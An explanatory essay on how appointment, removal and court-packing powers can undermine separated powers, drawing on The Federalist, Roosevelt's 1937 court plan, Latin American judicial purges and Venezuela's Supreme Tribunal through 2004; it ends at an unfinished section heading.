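# Appointment and removal power as the weak point of separated powers

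## Why separated powers depend on who fills the offices

Separation of powers means dividing a state's authority among different bodies, usually a legislature that makes the laws, an executive that carries them out and courts that decide disputes under them. Checks and balances are the partial controls these bodies have over one another. In the United States, the president can veto a bill, the Senate can refuse the president's choice of a judge or cabinet member, and the courts can decline to apply a statute that conflicts with the constitution. The two ideas conflict slightly, since complete separation would give no body any control over another, but most constitutions combine them.

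Each of these controls belongs to an office that someone has to fill. Here, a checker is any person, body or AI agent whose task is to review, stop or correct another. Appointment power is the power to decide who fills an office, and it includes nominating, confirming and swearing in. Removal power is the power to end someone's time in office before the term is over. If a government holds both powers over its own checkers, the checks can stop working without any change to the text of the constitution.

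### Madison's rule

The classic version of this worry comes from the debate over the American constitution of 1787. Critics complained that the draft blended the three powers instead of keeping them apart. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended the draft in a series of essays, *The Federalist*.

In *The Federalist 47*, Madison (1788) agreed with the Constitution's critics that putting all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands is tyranny, however the holders came by it. He disagreed with them about what the separation of powers forbids. The French writer Montesquieu, the leading authority on the principle, took Britain as his model, where the king appointed the judges and had a share in making the laws. Madison concluded that Montesquieu cannot have meant that the departments should have no control over each other, only that whoever holds the whole power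 of one department must not also hold the whole power of another.

Madison then goes through the state constitutions to show that all of them mix the powers somewhere. In nine of the eleven states he describes, the legislature chose the head of the executive or dominated the choice, and in several it filled the courts too. Virginia's constitution declared the three departments "separate and distinct", yet its legislature appointed the governor, the governor's council and the principal judges, and every three years it removed two council members of its choice.

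Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 48*, thought the declaration did no good and called such clauses "parchment barriers". He relied mainly on Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia, who reported that the state's judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their living, and some of them for staying in office. If the legislature took over their powers, therefore, "no opposition is likely to be made". It had already decided many disputes that belonged in court, and it was making a habit of directing the executive.

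Madison's other example is Pennsylvania, where a council of censors met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the branches had kept to the constitution. It found that the legislature had changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed, and had taken over cases that belonged to the courts. The executive had also committed breaches, but many arose from the war and most of the rest matched the legislature's wishes. Madison does not connect this with appointments, but by his own account the legislature dominated the yearly election of Pennsylvania's executive head. Two states and a former governor's grievances are thin evidence by modern standards, but they show the pattern one would expect if officers yield to those they depend on.

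Madison (1788) proposes a remedy in *The Federalist 51*. Each department "should have a will of its own", so its members should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this rule would require the people to choose legislators, executives and judges through unconnected channels. For the same reason, Madison did not want one department to control the salaries of another.

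Madison's remark in Federalist No. 51 that ambition must counteract ambition depends on how officeholders get and keep their posts. Officeholders will defend the powers of their office if their personal standing rises and falls with those powers. But if their standing depends on the goodwill of the body they are supposed to resist, ambition gives them a reason to yield to it.

### The exception for judges

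Madison did not apply his rule to the courts. Under the constitution he was defending, the president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them, so the two departments that judges must restrain also choose them. Madison accepted this for two reasons. Judges need unusual qualifications, and the method of choosing them should above all secure those. Their permanent tenure also "must soon destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever appointed them.

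Much of the argument depends on the claim about tenure, which Hamilton (1788) defends at greater length in *The Federalist 78*. He starts from the weakness of courts. The executive controls armed force and the legislature controls public money, while judges have only their judgment and need the executive's help even to enforce it. He argues that this weakness leaves courts in constant danger of being intimidated, and that nothing strengthens them as much as permanent tenure. The draft Constitution let judges serve during "good behaviour", which in practice means for life unless they commit serious misconduct.

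Hamilton argued that temporary commissions would be fatal to judges' independence, whoever issued them. Judges who needed the president or the legislature to renew them would try to please that branch. If they needed both, they would avoid offending either, and if they needed the voters, they would court popularity. The argument is strongest against renewable terms. A single long term with no reappointment, which Hamilton does not discuss separately, ends a judge's dependence on whoever grants renewals, though the judge may still worry about the next job.

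Hamilton (1788) wrote in *The Federalist 79* that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." The draft Constitution therefore let Congress raise a sitting judge's salary but never cut it. A judge could be removed only if the House of Representatives impeached him and the Senate convicted him. Hamilton opposed also allowing removal for inability, arguing that nobody can measure where ability ends and that trying to do so would mostly give scope to personal and party enmities.

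Charles Pinckney, a politician of the same period, thought that even with tenure, judges could never forget who had appointed them. In *Supreme Court Justices' Loyalty to the President*, Epstein and Posner (2016) quote him and test his claim using more than 29,000 votes that justices cast between 1937 and 2014 in cases involving the federal government. They compare each justice's votes under the appointing president with the same justice's votes under other presidents, controlling for the ideological distance between justice and president, whether the government had brought the appeal, and several other factors. All else equal, a justice sided with the government with probability 0.66 while the appointing president was in office and 0.61 otherwise.

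Madison was mostly right about gratitude, since only a small trace of dependence survives life tenure. Democratic appointees account for most of it, and among Republican appointees the difference is no longer statistically significant after controls are added. Epstein and Posner could not explain it by friendship with the president or earlier work for him. Tom Clark, a Truman ally, voted for the government more often under later presidents than under Truman.

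The same data show a larger effect, from ideology, that tenure cannot prevent. The probability of a justice voting for the government was 0.68 when the justice and president were very close in ideology and 0.49 when they were far apart. A president who appoints a like-minded judge does not need gratitude, because the judge can be fully independent and still rule the president's way for decades. Permanent tenure lets judges follow their own judgment, but the president has already chosen them for that judgment. More recently, Epstein (2023), in *Partisanship “All the Way Down” on the U.S. Supreme Court*, found wide gaps between the votes of Republican and Democratic appointees.

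Presidents may want personal loyalty from their appointees as well as shared views. The New Republic's *Trump Thinks the Supreme Court Works for Him*, a hostile opinion piece, describes Donald Trump demanding such loyalty from justices because he appointed them. He cannot dismiss the justices, which is the protection Madison and Hamilton were counting on.

### Nominating and confirming

Hamilton (1788) argues in *The Federalist 76* that the Senate can reject a nominee, but the president also names the next one, so everyone who reaches office is "in fact his choice". The Senate's restraint works mostly unseen, because a president who expects scrutiny will be ashamed, and afraid, to nominate people chosen mainly for their pliancy. This fits well with an episode that Epstein and Posner recount, in which George W. Bush nominated his White House counsel, Harriet Miers, to the Supreme Court in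 2005 and withdrew her name after conservatives accused him of cronyism.

This restraint needs a confirming body that is large, public and independent of the nominator. In *The Federalist 77*, Hamilton (1788) complained that New York instead filled its state offices through a council of three to five people, always including the governor, that met behind closed doors. The governor could often sway two of the other members, and could avoid a stubborn one by calling meetings when that member would find it hard to attend. Whoever controls a small selection committee's membership or calendar may also control the appointments, even though the committee looks like a safeguard.

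### The levers over a body's membership

Governments can change who sits on a court in ways other than the obvious ones, appointment and dismissal. *Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023) collects cases from around the world and sorts them by whether a government adds judges, reduces the number of judges, or replaces sitting judges with new ones. Most of the examples in the table come from that collection.

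| Lever | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Put forward only friends or the like-minded | Harry Truman chose his friend Fred Vinson for the US Supreme Court |
| Confirmation, and the majority it takes | Approve or block; a simple majority may let the governing party act alone, a higher one may give the opposition a say | The US Senate votes on the president's nominees |
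| Number of seats | Add friendly seats or abolish hostile ones | Carlos Menem enlarged Argentina's Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990 |
| Length of term | Shorten it, so that sitting members leave early | Brazil, 1968 |
| Retirement age | Lower it, so that a whole age group leaves at once | Bangladesh went from 65 to 62 in 1977, with immediate effect |
| Dismissal | Impeach, discipline or prosecute unwelcome members | El Salvador, 2021 |
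| Swearing in | Withhold the last formal step from someone already elected | Poland, 2015 |
| Empty seats | Nominate nobody and let the body shrink | Czech president Václav Klaus, 2003–05 and 2011–13 |

Kosař and Šipulová use "court packing" for any irregular change to a court's membership that creates a new majority or weakens the old one. Cases are easier to compare if the term means only changing a court's size or appointment rules so that one side can fill a majority of its seats, and "purge" means removing sitting judges or officials as a group, whether openly or through a general rule.

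A retirement age seems innocent, but a government could change it to force out sitting judges. Hamilton did not raise this possibility when he criticized New York's limit of sixty. He objected that most judges keep their faculties well past that age and that dismissal would leave old public servants without a living. A change meant to remove judges can usually be recognized by its effect on those already in office. When Britain introduced a retirement age of seventy-five for judges in 1959, it applied the limit only to new appointees, so Lord Denning, the last judge with life tenure, stayed until he was eighty-three.

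A government at odds with a court can also act against it without changing its membership. It can ignore rulings, narrow the court's jurisdiction (the range of cases it may hear), slash its budget, or require more votes for a decision. Kosař and Šipulová distinguish these tactics from court packing. The distinction matters because a court that has lost half its jurisdiction may still be independent in the other half, and a government that defies a ruling loses legitimacy.

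A captured court is one whose majority the government chose and which seldom rules against it on important matters. It keeps all its powers and can use them to help the government, by upholding its statutes and dismissing challenges to them. Hamilton warned of this danger in Federalist No. 78. He wrote that liberty has little to fear from judges alone but everything to fear from their union with another branch, which can come about through dependence despite "a nominal and apparent separation".

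### How many seats a majority takes

Suppose a court has *n* sitting judges, of whom *f* side with the government, and the government adds *k* seats and fills them all with friends. It now has *f* + *k* votes out of *n* + *k*. That is a majority when 2(*f* + *k*) > *n* + *k*, which simplifies to

*k* > *n* − 2*f*.

The right-hand side is the government's deficit, the number of hostile judges minus the number of friendly ones. Adding a friendly judge shrinks the deficit by one, as does removing a hostile judge and leaving the seat empty. Replacing a hostile judge with a friendly one shrinks it by two, because the hostile side loses a vote and the friendly side gains one.

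If five judges on a court of thirteen are friendly to the government and eight are not, the government can gain a majority by adding four seats and filling them with allies, which gives it nine votes of seventeen. It can also gain a majority by replacing two of the eight, which gives it seven votes of thirteen. Needing fewer new judges is one reason a purge can be more tempting than adding seats, though a purge is harder to pass off as routine reform.

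A government can also benefit from adding too few judges to win a majority. Kosař and Šipulová use the same thirteen-member court and add only two seats, which leaves the government with seven votes of fifteen. If striking down a law takes three-fifths of the bench, the eight critics had exactly enough votes before the change, but afterwards they are one short of the nine they need.

The formula counts only sitting judges, so vacancies matter. When Boris Yeltsin's 1993 constitution added four seats to the Russian Constitutional Court, two old seats were empty, so he had six to fill. Where a court decides cases in smaller panels, a majority on the important panel may be enough. The formula also treats judges as fixed votes, which they are not, so a government that wants certainty will aim for more than a majority of one. Earl Warren and William Brennan, for example, both disappointed Dwight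 Eisenhower, who had appointed them.

### When several checkers amount to one

Constitutions rarely rely on a single institution to block bad measures. A bad measure may have to get past a second chamber, a president and a court, and the protection this gives depends on how often they fail to stop the same measures.

Suppose three checkers each miss 30 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If they all miss the same faults, 30 percent get through, and the second and third checkers add nothing. Even partial overlap lets more faults through. If the three act as one in a tenth of cases, all catching the fault or all missing it, and judge independently in the rest, each still misses 30 percent, but the joint failure rate is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2.7, or about 5.4 percent, double the independent rate. If they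 act as one in half the cases, the joint rate is above 16 percent.

If one party picks the members of three bodies for their agreement with its programme, they will tend to find the same things unobjectionable, even if no one gives them orders. Jefferson saw that numbers alone are no protection, and wrote of Virginia's legislature that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one." In Federalist No. 51, Madison tried to make the people checking power differ from each other as well as be numerous, by splitting the legislature into two houses with different modes of election, different principles of action and as little connection as possible.

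The teaching text *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* points out that Madison did not allow for political parties that span all the institutions. A senator may care more about the president's success than about the Senate's powers, which weakens the tie between personal interest and office that Madison relied on. Such loyalty is seldom total. In Epstein and Posner's data, justices voted against the president who appointed them about a third of the time. But those figures include many routine cases, and a government needs its appointees' support mainly in the few cases that decide whether it keeps power.

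### Removal as a threat

Much of the effect of removal power comes from the threat of dismissal, without anyone losing a job. If an inspector with ten years left to serve and no comparable job to go to thinks one hostile report carries a one-in-five chance of dismissal, the expected cost of writing it is two years' salary. Some inspectors will write it anyway, but others will soften the wording or investigate something else.

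Jefferson described this dependence when he predicted that Virginia's officers would offer no opposition, and Hamilton wanted judges who would not be deterred from their duty by fear of ending up in a worse position. The power to enlarge a court can work in a similar way. Kosař and Šipulová include failed court-packing plans in their collection because even the threat of packing can have consequences.

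The number of dismissals is a poor measure of independence. There may be no dismissals because nobody can remove the judges, or because the judges are too frightened to offend the government. A rise in dismissals may mean that the government has become more aggressive or that the officials who check it have become braver. One public dismissal can also change the behaviour of hundreds of officials who keep their posts, because each of them reassesses their own risk of being dismissed.

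The grounds for removal matter as much as the formal power to remove. If the law allows dismissal only for proven misconduct, an official whose job is to check another branch can work out which acts are safe. A vague ground such as inability makes this hard to judge, and cautious officials will assume that fewer acts are safe. The procedure matters too, because a threat of dismissal is less credible when another body must consent than when one person can order it alone.

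Hamilton assumed in Federalist No. 77 that a president would need the Senate's consent "to displace as well as to appoint" executive officers. In 1789, after a debate in which Madison took a leading part, Congress accepted that the president could remove such officers alone. The Constitution guarantees tenure to federal judges, but not to officials who check the executive from inside it.

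## Roosevelt's failed plan of 1937 and how often court packing is tried

The best-known attempt at court packing began in February 1937, when President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint up to six more justices to the nine-member US Supreme Court. The plan had failed by the end of July, even though Roosevelt had recently won re-election in a landslide and his party held about three quarters of the seats in both houses.

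The quarrel was over the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic relief and regulation during the Depression. *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?* (Ho and Quinn, 2010) describes the usual view of the Court at the time. Four conservatives (Willis Van Devanter, James McReynolds, George Sutherland and Pierce Butler) opposed the programme, three liberals (Louis Brandeis, Benjamin Cardozo and Harlan Stone) mostly supported it, and Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Justice Owen Roberts were the swing votes. In the 1934 and 1935 terms, Hughes and Roberts sided with the conservatives often enough to strike down much of the New Deal.

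According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary* (1937), the Court struck down all or part of only 11 of the 2,699 statutes that Roosevelt signed in his first term. The committee was arguing against him, and simply counting statutes gives the National Industrial Recovery Act, a centrepiece of his programme, the same weight as a minor bill. But six new justices could not have saved that act, because all nine existing justices had voted against it and would still have outvoted them.

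### The bill and its official reason

The bill applied to every federal judge who had reached 70, had served at least ten years and did not retire within six months. For each one, the president would appoint an additional judge to the same court, up to 50 in all, including no more than six on the Supreme Court. Each new seat would be permanent.

Roosevelt's message to Congress presented the plan as a cure for overwork. His attorney general, Homer Cummings, supplied figures showing that the yearly number of cases filed per district judge had risen from 276 in 1913 to 484 in 1936. The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected this argument because the number of new judges would depend on the age of the sitting ones, whether or not their courts had a backlog. Only 25 of the 237 federal judges were over 70, and six of those sat on the Supreme Court. The bill also did not guarantee younger judges, because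 a president could appoint someone a month short of 70 who would then serve for ten years before the rule applied.

Cummings weakened the official reason when he told the committee that if the Court thought six more members would harm it, "it can avoid that result by resigning." Roosevelt largely dropped the pretence in a radio address on 9 March, when he said that the country had to save the Constitution from the Court. The committee quoted both men in its report of 14 June, which called the bill "a needless, futile, and utterly dangerous abandonment of constitutional principle". On 22 July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, and it never returned.

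### The arithmetic of nine seats

If Roosevelt could count only on Brandeis, Cardozo and Stone, he was behind six to three and needed four new seats to win without Hughes or Roberts. Six new seats would have given him nine votes of fifteen, one more than he needed.

The six justices over 70 were Hughes, Brandeis and the four conservatives. Under the bill, each one who stayed would add a seat and each one who left would open an existing seat, so Roosevelt would make six appointments either way. If all six stayed, his side would have nine votes of fifteen. If only the four conservatives left, it would have nine of eleven, and if all six left, eight of nine. Roosevelt would therefore have a majority in every case, through court packing where justices stayed and something close to a purge where they left.

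### Why the plan failed

Roosevelt's own party stopped his court-packing bill. Senior members of the House Judiciary Committee kept it from leaving committee, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. HistoryNet reports that seven of the ten senators who signed the Senate report against the bill were Democrats. Republicans held fewer than twenty Senate seats, so at least fifty of the seventy senators who voted against the bill in July were not Republicans, and nearly all of those were Democrats.

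One reason the Democratic signatories gave was that they would not always be in power. They argued that if Congress could enlarge the Court to get shorter working hours, a later Congress could enlarge it again to get longer ones. That argument persuades only politicians who expect to lose an election someday and live under judges the winners appointed.

A popular explanation for the plan's failure is that the Court began upholding laws of the kind it had been striking down. On 29 March 1937, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, it upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women by five votes to four, with Roberts in the majority. People later called this "the switch in time that saved nine", on the theory that Roberts had given way to Roosevelt's threat. But Roberts had already voted to uphold the law when the justices voted in private on 19 December 1936, about seven weeks before Roosevelt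 announced his plan. That vote split four to four because Stone, who favoured such laws, was away ill.

Roberts's voting did change, however. Ho and Quinn analysed every non-unanimous case from early 1932 to mid-1941. Roberts voted with all three liberals in 18 percent of such cases in the 1935 term and 73 percent in the 1936 term. His agreement with all four conservatives fell from 68 percent to 18 percent. Ho and Quinn place the change most probably at the start of the 1936 term, soon after the election. The plan therefore did not cause it, though the election result or the wider talk in Congress of curbing the Court may have. Their method cannot distinguish these causes from a change in Roberts's legal views.

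The timing fits better with the separate claim that the Court's change helped to kill the plan. Nobody outside the Court knew about the December vote until the justices published the decision, in the middle of the fight. In April they also upheld the Wagner Act, a major New Deal labour law. Democrats who disliked the bill could now say it was unnecessary. But opposition in Congress was fierce before 29 March, so the rulings cannot be the whole explanation.

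Van Devanter's announcement in mid-May that he would retire had a similar effect. His replacement would give Roosevelt four dependable votes out of nine, and either Hughes or Roberts could supply the fifth. To win without them, Roosevelt now needed two extra seats instead of four. He could have declared victory, but he fought on. Joseph Robinson, the Senate majority leader, was still gathering votes for a weaker version when he died on 14 July, and the remaining support collapsed.

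Public opinion probably mattered less. A month after the announcement, 47 percent of Americans favoured the plan and 53 percent opposed it, according to Gallup's *A Supreme Court Power Play*, and the country stayed closely divided for months. That split left senators free to vote either way. Opinion was also not an independent force, because support for the Court moved with what the justices did, as Caldeira found in *Public Opinion and the U.S. Supreme Court* (1987) using 18 Gallup polls from February to June 1937.

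### Patience as a substitute

Roosevelt got his majority anyway. Hugo Black replaced Van Devanter in August 1937 and Stanley Reed replaced Sutherland in January 1938, giving Roosevelt five dependable votes of nine less than a year after he proposed the plan. By July 1941 he had chosen seven of the nine justices. Over twelve years he appointed eight new justices and promoted Stone to chief justice. Ho and Quinn attribute the Court's lasting transformation overwhelmingly to these appointees. Within three terms they had made Roberts its most conservative member, although his shift to the left seems to have been temporary.

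This was partly luck. Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola (2017), in *Los legados de la inestabilidad judicial en América Latina*, a study of Latin American high courts that uses the United States for comparison, put the chance that a US justice leaves in a typical year at about 6 percent. If departures are independent, the chance that none of nine justices leaves in four years, as happened in Roosevelt's first term, is 0.94 to the power of 36, or about 11 percent. Roosevelt needed two of the six unreliable justices to go. At 6 percent a year each, the first departure takes about 2.8 years on average and the second another 3.3, for a total of roughly six years. A president with two terms can reasonably hope to get both vacancies in that time, but a government that expects to lose the next election can't.

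Governments can also encourage judges to leave by offering them better retirement terms. Roosevelt's message endorsed a separate proposal to give Supreme Court justices the retirement terms that other federal judges already had. Congress passed it in March 1937, and Van Devanter retired under it in June. Judges still decide for themselves whether to accept a pension, and whichever president is in office can fill the seats of those who do.

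A president who waits for vacancies can still end up choosing most of a court. But this takes longer than adding seats, the Senate must consent to each appointment, and the next president gets the same chance.

### Other changes to American courts

The US Constitution does not fix the number of justices, so Congress can change it by ordinary statute, and had done so seven times before 1937. The Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed all seven changes and found no precedent for Roosevelt's bill. The enlargements of 1807, 1837 and 1863 took the Court from six seats to ten. They followed the country's westward expansion, at a time when justices also travelled to hold trials.

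Other changes look more political. In 1801 a defeated Federalist Congress voted to shrink the Court from six seats to five at the next vacancy, and Thomas Jefferson's supporters said the aim was to deny him an appointment. They restored the sixth seat a year later. In 1866 Congress, at odds with President Andrew Johnson, barred new appointments until the Court had fallen from ten members to seven. It had reached eight when Ulysses Grant took office in 1869, and Congress then set the number at nine. Grant filled two vacancies, and his appointees' votes reversed a ruling against paper money. The committee cleared him of packing because Congress had passed the nine-seat law ten months before that ruling and one of the vacancies came from a resignation.

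The committee wanted to show that Roosevelt's bill was unprecedented, so its generous reading of the earlier cases deserves some suspicion. Even so, the plainly partisan changes of 1801 and 1866 took seats away from a president and did not fill any. They show that Congress was willing to use the Court's size against a president, but neither change gave its supporters a new majority on the Court.

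Congress has not changed the number of Supreme Court justices since 1869, but some states have enlarged their supreme courts. Zschirnt's *Packing State Supreme Courts* (2024) examines successful and failed attempts to do so, and notes that scholars have paid them much less attention than federal court packing.

Proposals to enlarge the US Supreme Court are active again. *Legislation to Expand the Supreme Court*, a list by the campaign group Supreme 13, includes a bill that Representative Al Green introduced in May 2026 to raise the number of justices from nine to thirteen. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee. The Court has six Republican appointees and three Democratic ones, so four is the smallest number of new seats that would give the Democratic side a majority, seven to six, which is the same arithmetic as in 1937.

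House Republicans responded with a constitutional amendment to fix the number of justices at nine. It won 212 votes to 206 on 2 September 2026, far short of the two-thirds it needed (de Guzman, 2026, *How Democrats Are Pushing for a Supreme Court Overhaul*). It would then have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate and ratification by 38 states.

Enlargement is not close either. As of mid-October, Supreme 13's *Supreme Court Expansion Endorsements* counted nine of the 100 senators and 79 of the 435 representatives as supporters. Kuo (2026), in *A “Baker’s Dozen” Justices*, points out that even with Democratic majorities in both houses, a bill would need a president willing to sign it and either 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster or an end to the filibuster.

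### Counting beyond the famous cases

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often governments try to pack courts. People remember Roosevelt's plan because it failed so publicly, and most foreign examples because they succeeded. In *Court-Packing in Venezuela*, Mariner (2004) compares Roosevelt's defeat with the successes of Carlos Menem in Argentina and Alberto Fujimori in Peru. Such a list cannot be used to calculate how often packing is tried. Nor can Kosař and Šipulová's wider collection, because they searched for cases of packing and did not follow a fixed set of courts over time.

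Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola tracked more than 3,000 members of supreme and constitutional courts in a fixed set of 18 Latin American countries from 1900 to 2010 and counted the years in which most of a supreme court's members left at once.

| Country | Years in which most of the supreme court left, 1900–2010 | Chance that a justice left in a typical year |
|---|---|---|
| United States (for comparison) | 0 | 6% |
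| Brazil | 0 | 9% |
| Costa Rica | 3 | 9% |
| Bolivia | 22 | 24% |
| Honduras | 23 | 24% |
| El Salvador | 26 | 24% |

El Salvador's supreme court thus lost most of its members about once every four years, while Chile's did so once in the whole period. The countries differ so much that a regional average would mean little.

These counts measure turnover, so they can include mass departures that were not purges. A whole bench can change lawfully where justices serve fixed terms that end together. Single-year counts also miss many forced departures, because Argentine governments often pushed justices out over several years. LawTransform's *Manipulating Courts in New Democracies*, describing Castagnola's research, reports that 63 percent of the Argentine Supreme Court justices who left after 1900 were forced out.

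V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to score each country's institutions every year, has separate indicators for judicial purges and for adding judges on political grounds. Because the scores depend on how the experts interpret a government's intentions, they are more useful for following a country over time than for counting attempts at court packing.

The success rate is harder still to establish. Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola record departures, so their data would omit a plan that failed in the legislature, as Roosevelt's did. An estimate of the odds of success based on completed purges would be close to 100 percent and meaningless.

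The predictors of departures are clearer. Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola estimated each justice's odds of leaving in a given year, allowing for time served, the end of fixed terms, the country and several political and economic conditions. A new constitution multiplied the odds by 2.4, the collapse of democracy by 2.3 and a constitutional amendment affecting the judiciary by 2.1. A transition to democracy multiplied them by 1.9, so new democracies also remove judges they inherited, sometimes with good reason. A new administration raised the odds by a third. Justices appointed by the current administration had only about half the odds of leaving that other justices had, which is hard to explain if departures were mostly due to age or health.

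Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola also estimate that a justice's odds of leaving were about 60 percent higher on a court that had lost a quarter of its members a year over the previous two decades than on one that had lost 5 percent a year. They suggest that each purge damages the court's standing and leaves a partisan bench, which gives the next government both an excuse and a motive to purge again. This is close to what the Senate committee had predicted in 1937. The statistics cannot prove this explanation, because some slowly changing condition, such as weak parties, could have produced both the earlier purges and the later ones. The cycle does sometimes end, as it did in Colombia, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic, where turnover fell over the long run. But by 2010 turnover in Bolivia, Honduras, Guatemala and Venezuela was on what the two researchers called an alarming trend.

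## Venezuela: enlarging, purging and shrinking the Supreme Tribunal, 1999 to 2026

Venezuela's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, had 20 seats under the constitution of 1999. The governing party raised the number to 32 in 2004, cut it back to 20 in 2022 and restored it to 32 in May 2026. In between, it dismissed one justice, pushed others into retirement and filled 13 seats in the last days of the outgoing legislature, just after losing the legislative election.

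### The courts that Chávez inherited

Hugo Chávez became president in 1999 after promising, like his rivals, to clean up the courts. Human Rights Watch's *The Courts*, an account of the decade after he took office, cites a 1998 United Nations survey in which only 0.8 percent of Venezuelans had confidence in the judiciary. Isaías Rodríguez, who later served as attorney general, told Human Rights Watch that the country's top administrative court used to have set fees for deciding different kinds of case.

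Chávez convened an assembly to write a new constitution, and in August 1999 the assembly declared a judicial emergency and suspended judges' tenure. It set up a commission that could suspend any judge who faced seven complaints or a criminal investigation, or who seemed too rich for a judge's salary (Human Rights Watch, *Rigging the Rule of Law*, 2004). The commission removed hundreds of judges within months. Even Chávez's opponents supported the purge at first.

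The new constitution gave each justice of the Tribunal a single term of 12 years. The National Assembly could dismiss a justice only by a two-thirds vote, and only after the attorney general, the ombudsman and the comptroller, who together form the "citizen branch", had found that the justice had committed a serious offence. These rules came close to what Hamilton wanted for American judges, except that they set a long fixed term instead of life tenure.

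In March 2000 the constituent assembly, which Chávez's supporters dominated, chose all 20 justices almost unanimously. By early 2004 Venezuelan lawyers generally believed that ten of them supported Chávez and ten opposed him. His side had been free to choose the justices but lost the support of half of them within four years, because politics had polarised and the justices had secure terms.

### Two rulings against the government

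In April 2002 a coup briefly removed Chávez from office. That August a narrow majority of the Tribunal found too little evidence to open criminal proceedings against four generals accused of taking part in the coup. The day after the ruling, the government's majority in the National Assembly created a commission to investigate the justices. Four months later the Assembly voted to annul the appointment of Franklin Arrieche, who had written the ruling, on the ground that he had given false information about his qualifications. The Tribunal blocked his removal with a temporary order, which was still in force in 2004.

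The second dispute concerned a referendum on whether to recall Chávez. In March 2004 the National Electoral Council rejected 876,017 of the 2,708,510 signatures on the opposition's petition, leaving it short of the required number. The Tribunal's Electoral Chamber, where two of the three members sided with the opposition, ruled that the signatures were valid and the vote should go ahead. A week later the Constitutional Chamber claimed jurisdiction and overturned that ruling. The opposition had to start collecting signatures again.

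The government therefore won, but narrowly. Its majority in the Constitutional Chamber was three to two, according to *Crafting a Chavista Court* (2009), an analysis on the English-language news and opinion site Caracas Chronicles. The win also depended on a contested claim that this chamber could overrule the others.

### The law of May 2004

Chávez signed a new law on the Tribunal in May 2004, during the recall dispute. The constitution requires a two-thirds vote to change laws of this kind, but the governing coalition passed it by simple majority, as Human Rights Watch's *Separation of Powers Under Assault* explains. The coalition also changed the text after votes and merged articles to avoid debating each one.

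The law added 12 seats to the Tribunal, two in each of its six chambers. It also allowed a candidate who failed to win two-thirds of the Assembly in three votes to win a seat by simple majority in a fourth. All 20 existing justices had received at least two-thirds, although Venezuelan jurists disagreed about whether the constitution required it. The fourth vote removed the opposition's bargaining power, since a coalition with a slim majority could now fill seats on its own after three failed votes.

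Two other provisions made it easier to remove sitting justices. If the three officials of the citizen branch unanimously found that a justice had committed a serious offence and sought dismissal, the justice was suspended until the Assembly voted. The law set a ten-day deadline for calling that vote, but nobody could enforce it, so the Assembly's president could leave a justice suspended indefinitely. A separate statute defined serious offences broadly enough to include decisions that damaged "the interests of the Nation".

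The Assembly could also annul a justice's appointment by simple majority. The grounds were false information given during selection, a public attitude that harmed the Tribunal's "majesty or prestige", and conduct that harmed its functioning. Annulment had the same effect as dismissal, which required a two-thirds vote. Iris Varela, a legislator in the governing coalition, said the law would get rid of ten justices who she claimed had backed the coup.

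The full court was split ten to ten, so one more friendly justice would have given the government a majority, but the law added 12 seats. The Electoral Chamber had one friendly member and two hostile ones, so the government needed two new seats there to win by three to two. Human Rights Watch suggested that this was why the law enlarged every chamber, since the Electoral Chamber had the lightest caseload and the weakest case for more judges.

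### Seventeen appointments to twelve new seats

In June 2004 the Assembly used the new annulment power to remove Arrieche by simple majority. He appealed again, but this time the Constitutional Chamber rejected his petition, and a few months later it revoked his ruling on the coup.

In May the attorney general told Human Rights Watch that he thought the new suspension rule could not apply retroactively. In June the citizen branch, of which he was one of three members, found that the two opposition-minded justices of the Electoral Chamber, Alberto Martini and Rafael Hernández, had committed a serious offence in their March ruling. Both retired soon afterwards, before anyone could suspend them, and state radio reported that they did so to avoid the sanction.

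In December 2004 the Assembly appointed 17 justices, 12 to new seats and five to vacancies, including those left by Arrieche, Martini and Hernández. Some accounts mention only 12 because, as Human Rights Watch explained at the time, they count only the new seats. If the court had been split ten to ten, the new seats alone would have given the government 22 of 32 votes. All 17 appointments would have given it 25 to 27, depending on which side the other two departing justices had been on.

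The Assembly also named 32 substitutes, who sit when a justice is absent or recused. These appointments mattered because substitutes had taken part in the 2002 ruling on the generals, after the Tribunal recused two pro-Chávez justices, and in the Electoral Chamber's ruling on the signatures.

Opposition legislators did not see the list of nominees until the vote. Just before its publication, Pedro Carreño, a pro-government legislator, promised that this time his side would not harm its own interests, and that among the candidates "there is no one who will act against us".

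### The government's defence

Supporters of the law said the justices' workload justified more seats. Roosevelt had made the same argument in 1937, and it was no stronger in Venezuela. Justices told Human Rights Watch that only two or three of the six chambers struggled with their caseloads. Iván Rincón, the Tribunal's president and reputedly a Chávez ally, could only suggest that extra justices in the other chambers might help with administration.

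The better argument was that the opposition had already politicised the court. Officials pointed to the ruling on the generals, and to lower-court judges who had failed to act against allegedly illegal conduct during a general strike that cost billions of dollars in oil revenue. Human Rights Watch itself called the ruling on the generals highly questionable, and Caracas Chronicles, which was critical of Chávez, described a group of justices as strongly committed to the opposition.

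But the law did nothing to make the justices less partisan. The government could have enlarged the court and kept the two-thirds vote for the new seats, which would have forced the two sides to agree on candidates. Officials answered such worries with a nonbinding promise that those with power over judges would use it with restraint.

The Tribunal later developed a more radical justification. Figueroa García-Herreros (2019), in *Derecho, dominación y hegemonía*, reconstructs the legal theory behind the Constitutional Chamber's rulings. The theory treats law as a tool of political struggle and the court as a supporter of the socialist project. Under it, a justice who rules for the government is doing the job properly, so a court that adopts this theory no longer acts as a check on the government.

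### Lower-court judges without tenure

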